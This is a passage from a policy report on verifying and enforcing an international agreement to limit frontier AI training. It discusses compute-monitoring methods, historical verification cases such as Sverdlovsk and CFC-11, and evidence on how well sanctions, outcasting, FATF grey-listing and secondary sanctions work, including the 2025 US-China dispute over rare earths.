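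A single measurement, such as power use, is rarely enough. A meter can show that 10,000 chips were busy all night, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to be hard to tell from power alone whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, especially if a government is trying to disguise the work. Baker and colleagues would combine the meters with checks on the work itself. The owner would submit a record of the work, and inspectors would repeat random pieces of it on a separate cluster and compare the results. Both governments would have to trust that this cluster would not leak the code or data, and nobody has built one for this purpose.

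The inspectors would then add up the chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 694,000 hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out a secret run of that size. With 100,000 chips, the share rises to more than 99%. A medium-sized run could therefore be easier to hide in a large declared data centre than in a secret warehouse.

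Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can move in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, might have fast connections between its own chips but a very slow one to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but training a model jointly with other groups would be inefficient, because they would have to exchange enormous updates. The limit would counter scattered training without requiring inspectors to see any code, but it would not affect unregistered chips.

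Methods that rely on people are closer to being ready, because governments already know how to interview scientists and protect informants. A frontier project needs many staff who could reveal it, though the 111-chip laboratory might need very few. Whistleblowing is also much more dangerous in some countries than in others, so a treaty that relied on it could subject American companies to closer scrutiny than Chinese ones.

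Most of the technical methods still need years of research. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often use physical access in place of missing technology, but that depends on how much access each side will accept.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how the same problem helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered three. Each visit would have provided reassurance but also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

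Daley argues that AI worsens the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting a laboratory's secrets, because better tools for analysing inspection data can reveal more of both. The fear is reasonable when a few pages of code may save a rival months of work. Baker and colleagues try to avoid the problem with devices that reveal only whether a developer followed the rule. But both governments would have to trust the devices, and each would suspect the other of tampering with them.

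### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The secret Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. It continued for more than 15 years after the 1972 treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975, and the treaty did not provide for inspections. Much of the programme belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that also did ordinary pharmaceutical work. The fermenters and laboratories looked much like those of a vaccine manufacturer, and foreigners could not visit the secret parts.

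An accident once gave outsiders evidence of the programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, but without access to the city, outside scientists could not determine the cause, and some found the Soviet explanation plausible. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, traced the outbreak to the laboratory by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of it.

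Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Pasechnik's defection supports the case for relying on insiders, but it came 14 years after the ban took effect, and a secret AI project might need only a few months.

### The return of CFC-11

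CFC-11 is a gas that damages the ozone layer and was once used to make insulating foam. Countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, to stop producing it by 2010.

Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012, which suggested that somebody was making the gas again.

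A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019), by Matthew Rigby and colleagues, attributed at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded higher levels of the gas when the wind came from certain parts of China, and the researchers modelled the path of the air to estimate where the emissions came from. Undercover investigators from a campaign group had meanwhile found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase.

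Illegal production of CFC-11 could be detected because the gas escapes into the air and spreads around the world. It has no natural source and lasts for decades, so scientists could compare the amount in the air with the amount that should have been there. They had also been measuring it long before anyone cheated, and stations outside China did not need Beijing's permission. The Soviet biological weapons programme normally released nothing that foreigners could measure, and its equipment also had civilian uses, so outsiders had to wait for an accident or a defector to reveal it.

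Even the CFC-11 evidence was slow and incomplete. Scientists announced the increase about six years after it began, and they never traced all of it to its sources because few monitoring stations were close enough to the other possible ones.

A secret training run is more like the Soviet laboratories. It gives off heat and uses electricity, but so does a lawful data centre, and a station in Japan cannot measure what a warehouse in Shandong is computing. The main difference is that the Soviet Union could grow its own bacteria, while a secret AI laboratory needs chips from one of a handful of factories. A register of every new chip would be the nearest equivalent to the atmospheric measurements, because it would give inspectors an expected total to compare with what they found. But a register that began in 2027 would not include chips already smuggled into China, and Beijing would have to agree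 before it could cover chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes.

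## Whether outside pressure changes what governments do

If Beijing refused to register those chips, other governments would have to persuade it or put pressure on it. The usual form of pressure short of force is economic sanctions, which restrict trade, finance or travel to make a government change its policy. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) counts about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier. Democracies use sanctions more than autocracies do.

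### How often sanctions succeed

The most familiar estimate is that sanctions succeed 34% of the time. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) judged 70 of 204 attempts between 1914 and 2000 to be successes. They scored each attempt from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. An attempt counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more, so a partly achieved goal with a modest contribution from sanctions (3 × 3) passes, but a complete victory in which sanctions played a minor part (4 × 2) does not. Hufbauer called these "tolerant standards" in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*.

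Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition, which covered 115 cases, and accepted only five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and if there was no more credible explanation. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to force, found no real concession in eight, judged that six were not sanctions, and considered three unclear. One of the 40 was the League of Nations' 1925 action against Greece, in which the League had rejected sanctions and chosen a show of naval force.

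Pape's recount is a good warning against crediting sanctions with results achieved by military force. But he asks how often sanctions work alone, and governments often combine them with military threats.

Newer databases cover far more cases. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) lists 1,412, including threats that were never carried out. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,547 cases of imposed sanctions since 1950. Its records of whether each goal was met are based mainly on official statements by the governments imposing the sanctions. Using an earlier version of this database, The New York Times (2022) reported that sanctions had at least partly achieved about half of their goals.

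| Source | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | Goal at least partly met, with a modest or larger contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | Significant concession with no better explanation | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strictest measure | Target gives in at least partly; unknown outcomes count as failures | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues, loosest measure | Target gives in or negotiates a settlement; unknown outcomes left out | 56% |
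| The New York Times | Official statements indicate that the goal was at least partly met | About 50% |

The highest estimates of how often sanctions work warrant the most caution. The government that imposed the sanctions usually makes concessions in a settlement too, and a government that drops sanctions after many years has a reason to say they worked.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

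Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that studies of imposed sanctions miss many of the cases in which the threat of sanctions succeeded. Suppose a government threatens 100 others with sanctions, and 40 of them believe the threat and would rather give in than suffer the sanctions. Those 40 give in before any sanctions begin. If six of the other 60 give in after sanctions are imposed, a historian who looks only at imposed sanctions finds six successes in 60, or 10%, although the policy worked 46 times in 100.

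Drezner collected 195 cases in which the United States pressed other countries over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental protection. American law requires officials to announce such threats formally, so they are easier to find than threats over security, which governments often make in private. The target country made significant concessions in 67% of the cases that ended with a threat, compared with 42% of those in which the United States went on to impose sanctions.

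Data from Morgan and colleagues suggest a smaller gap. If settlements count as successes and unknown outcomes as failures, threats alone succeeded in 262 of 567 cases (46%) and imposed sanctions in 314 of 845 (37%). Governments probably don't bother to threaten when they expect to fail, which may make threats look more effective than they are.

Drezner's cases are a fair guide to AI disputes over regulatory demands, such as asking a country to supervise its data centres, but they are weak evidence about whether a great power would halt a military project.

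### What makes success more likely

The results of Hufbauer and colleagues differ a lot with the demand and the target:

| | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| What the sanctions demand | Modest policy change: 51% | Anything larger: 30% |
| Earlier relations | Cordial: 46% | Antagonistic: 19% |
| Type of government | Democracy: 47% | Autocracy: 28% |

Friendly governments give in to pressure more often, partly because they have more trade and aid to lose and partly because they worry less that one concession will lead to another. Drezner points out that a government expecting many more disputes with a rival has reason to resist even when resisting is expensive, because conceding weakens it for the next dispute. Pape notes that autocrats can often protect their supporters and shift the harm onto their opponents.

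Successful sanctions also tended to do more economic damage. Excluding the extreme case of Iraq, they cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income, compared with 1.6% for sanctions that failed. Trade dependence was a weak predictor of success. Targets did 33% of their trade with the country imposing the sanctions when these succeeded and 29% when they failed, although the gap was wider for the most ambitious demands. When Hufbauer and colleagues tested many factors together, several, including trade, were no longer statistically reliable predictors.

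Sanctions seem to work better when several countries impose them together. In Morgan and colleagues' data, sanctions by several countries succeeded 51% of the time on the strict definition, compared with 31% for sanctions by one country. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues tested which factors still predicted success when they changed the statistical model. The involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target were most consistently linked to success, for threats as well as sanctions.

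### Libya, Iran and North Korea

Three governments that came under pressure over nuclear weapons had very different experiences of complying.

Libya had been under UN sanctions since 1992 over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. Its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, handed over two suspects in 1999 and gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq. Under Pape's test, the credit would probably go to fear of invasion. But Libya had already offered in 1999 to discuss its chemical weapons, and Hufbauer and colleagues treat the promise to lift sanctions as an important inducement.

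Gaddafi was rewarded when the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and Western oil companies returned. In 2011, however, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. NATO intervened because he was attacking civilians, but it would have been far more reluctant to bomb a country with nuclear weapons. North Korea's foreign ministry made that point publicly at the time.

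Iran agreed in July 2015 to limits on its nuclear programme. Its oil exports had roughly halved since 2011, because Europe had stopped buying and the United States had threatened foreign banks that handled the payments. The United States also dropped its demand that Iran stop all uranium enrichment. Iran disconnected about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, and its oil exports recovered.

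In May 2018 President Trump left the agreement and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran had received little more than two years of sanctions relief for complying. European governments wanted to save the deal but could not make their companies stay in Iran. The French oil company Total, for example, withdrew rather than risk American penalties. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and American and Israeli aircraft bombed its nuclear sites in 2025.

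North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The United States already had an embargo on the country and had little trade left to cut. In September 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering North Korean money. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million, and banks in other countries began refusing North Korean business. These measures hurt North Korea, but it boycotted disarmament talks and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

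North Korea has carried out five more nuclear tests since its first in 2006. China has kept trading with it, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on the country. North Korea is still very poor, but no country has invaded it.

Pressure apparently helped produce agreements with Libya and Iran, but what happened afterwards gives other governments good reason to doubt that rewards for disarming will last. That doubt would be a serious problem for an AI agreement, because a country that stopped training frontier models could fall years behind before it learned that the other side had broken its promise. Chips delivered in advance would be more convincing than a promise to lift sanctions, though the country could then keep the chips and cheat.

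### Shutting violators out

Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argued in *Outcasting* (2011) that law doesn't need police to be effective. A community can instead deny the benefits of membership to those who break its rules, which they call outcasting. The medieval church did this by excommunicating people, and countries do it when they withdraw trade privileges from a government that has broken a trade agreement. Outcasting suits international law because each country acts on its own territory, by closing its ports or markets.

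The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging gases has some of the most successful rules of this kind. Its members stopped importing the gases from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of refrigerators and other goods containing the gases. A non-member that followed the protocol's limits could avoid these bans.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett argued that the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members gave countries a reason to join. Without them, a country could stay out, enjoy a healthier ozone layer and attract factories that were leaving member countries. The restrictions made staying out more expensive as more countries joined. The threat to impose them was also believable, because they protected members' own industries from outside competitors.

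A simplified, invented example shows how this works. A country has ten trading partners, each worth 1 to it, and joining the agreement would cost it 2. Members trade only with each other, and so do outsiders. If k of the ten partners have joined, the country gets k − 2 by joining and 10 − k by staying out. Joining pays when

k − 2 > 10 − k,

which means that k must be more than 6. With three members nobody else wants to join, but with seven everybody does. If a fund pays the cost of joining, k has to be only more than 5.

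Funding helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol. They joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for developing countries' switch to other chemicals. Every UN member now belongs, and members have hardly ever had to use the protocol's trade bans against an outsider. But membership did not prevent cheating by companies inside a member state, as the return of CFC-11 in China showed.

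An AI agreement could start with fewer members than the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging gases, because a country that needs advanced chips cares mainly about whether the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands have joined. But manufacturers had found substitutes for those gases, while a government that wants the most capable AI has no substitute for it. Refusing to sell chips to non-members would also cost Nvidia sales, so American companies would lobby for exceptions.

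### A blacklist that banks enforce

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It cannot fine anybody, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and a shorter blacklist of the worst cases.

When the Financial Action Task Force puts a country on its grey list for weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, banks impose most of the penalty. Julia Morse explained in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that banks treat a listing as a sign of risk, so they check payments from the country more closely, charge more or close accounts. Local businesses then press their government to get the country off the list. In earlier work, Morse found that listed countries made financing terrorism a crime sooner than others, especially if they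 depended heavily on international markets. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

The United Arab Emirates was on the FATF's grey list from 2022 to 2024 and got off it by tightening supervision and prosecuting more cases. Iran and North Korea have stayed on the blacklist for years, since few banks would deal with them anyway. Powerful countries have more protection. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia, although Ukraine wanted it to.

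Wagman, who proposed the pact on AI warning signs, used to chair the FATF's risk group. A body like the FATF could list countries that don't supervise their AI developers or data centres. Banks take the FATF's lists seriously partly because regulators can fine them heavily for handling dirty money, and cloud companies and chip sellers would need a similar reason to take an AI list seriously. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November chip rule already works a little like a grey list, because the commerce secretary can add countries to the five that need licences. But one government controls that list, and its purpose is to address the diversion of chips to China, so a country can't get off it by making AI safer.

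### Secondary sanctions and the ways around them

Secondary sanctions penalise third parties, such as foreign banks, for dealing with the target. A bank forced to choose between Iranian customers and access to dollars will nearly always choose dollars. Banks knew how large the penalties could be because in 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had to pay $8.9 billion for processing transactions for countries under American sanctions.

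A study by Kwon and others, cited by Felbermayr and colleagues, found that American pressure on third countries hurt Cuba more than losing trade with the United States did. But such pressure works only if the threat behind it is believable. A 1996 law allowed the United States to penalise foreign companies that invested in Iran's oil and gas, but it waived the penalties for European firms, so Iran kept its access to Western money and equipment.

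Sanctioned countries also find other trading partners. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its trade with the countries sanctioning it fell by about 24% relative to its trade with others, according to Yalcin and colleagues. Trading with China, India and Turkey became easier, and the researchers think the gains might even outweigh Russia's losses. China and India's combined share of Russia's crude oil exports rose from about 26% in 2021 to close to 75% in early 2023. The effect also varied by sanctioning country, with American and Canadian sanctions reducing trade the most and British and Japanese ones the least.

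In December 2023 the United States threatened secondary sanctions on foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry. Several large Chinese and Turkish banks delayed or refused Russian payments, and traders moved to smaller banks with no American business to lose. Chinese AI companies similarly avoided export restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in South-east Asia. But advanced chips have far fewer suppliers than oil or banking services, so a ban on them should be harder to get around.

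### Countries that host data centres

Outside pressure is most likely to work on host countries. Malaysia, for example, is friendly with the United States, depends on American chips and wants its data centre boom to continue. Washington's main demand, that operators check who their customers are, is also fairly modest. Malaysia's quick cooperation with the November rule, which threatens governments that tolerate evasion, is the kind of early concession Drezner would expect.

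The UAE gave up more. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, said in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese equipment to keep its access to American technology. G42's investment arm then sold its shares in Chinese companies. The reward was unusually clear and came quickly. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and the following year the United States agreed to let the UAE buy large numbers of advanced chips.

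This success has limits, partly because China is Malaysia's largest trading partner and could punish it for going too far. A host will also resist more if a demand threatens most of its data centre income, or if Huawei can offer enough chips to replace Nvidia's. The United States has mostly used its influence to keep Chinese companies out, so there is little evidence yet of what a host would do if Washington asked it to stop an American or local developer from running a dangerous experiment.

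### What happened when China retaliated

China is a much harder target. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, the typical country imposing sanctions had an economy about 105 times as large as its target's, but America's economy is less than twice as large as China's. Past sanctions that succeeded cost their targets an average of 3.3% of national income, which for China would be roughly $600 billion a year. China exported a little over $500 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, and it could sell many of them elsewhere.

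China is also an autocracy and a rival. Attempts to get an autocracy to make a major policy change, other than changing its regime or limiting its military, succeeded 9% of the time. There were few cases, but it would be surprising if trade sanctions made Beijing stop training frontier models.

In 2025 China showed it could also apply pressure. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in magnets for cars, missiles and many other products. In April, after Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks Ford had to stop production at a Chicago factory because it was short of magnets.

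The United States and China reached a truce in May and another deal in June. In July the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip weaker than the H100, after blocking those sales in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the decision was connected to the agreement on rare earths.

After the United States extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies in late September, China announced much broader controls on 9 October. Copying the idea behind America's foreign direct product rule, it required licences for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Exports for making advanced chips, or for AI with potential military uses, would need case-by-case approval.

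Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a deal when they met on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its blacklist expansion and cut one of its tariffs from 20% to 10%. Many of the Chinese rules had not yet taken effect, so a count of imposed sanctions could leave out one of the most successful economic threats of recent years. The deal was still a compromise, because China also made concessions, including a promise to buy American soybeans.

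The United States issued the November 2026 chip rule even though it knew China might retaliate, so fear of losing rare earths has not prevented every new restriction. Washington is also paying for new mines and magnet factories, but these will take years to replace Chinese supplies. China will also need years to replace the most advanced foreign chips.

While the United States and China depend on each other, each can make the other's sanctions very expensive. The United States can still slow Chinese developers by withholding chips, even if Beijing doesn't change its policy. Getting Beijing to admit inspectors is harder, and would probably require an offer that it values and expects the next American president to honour.
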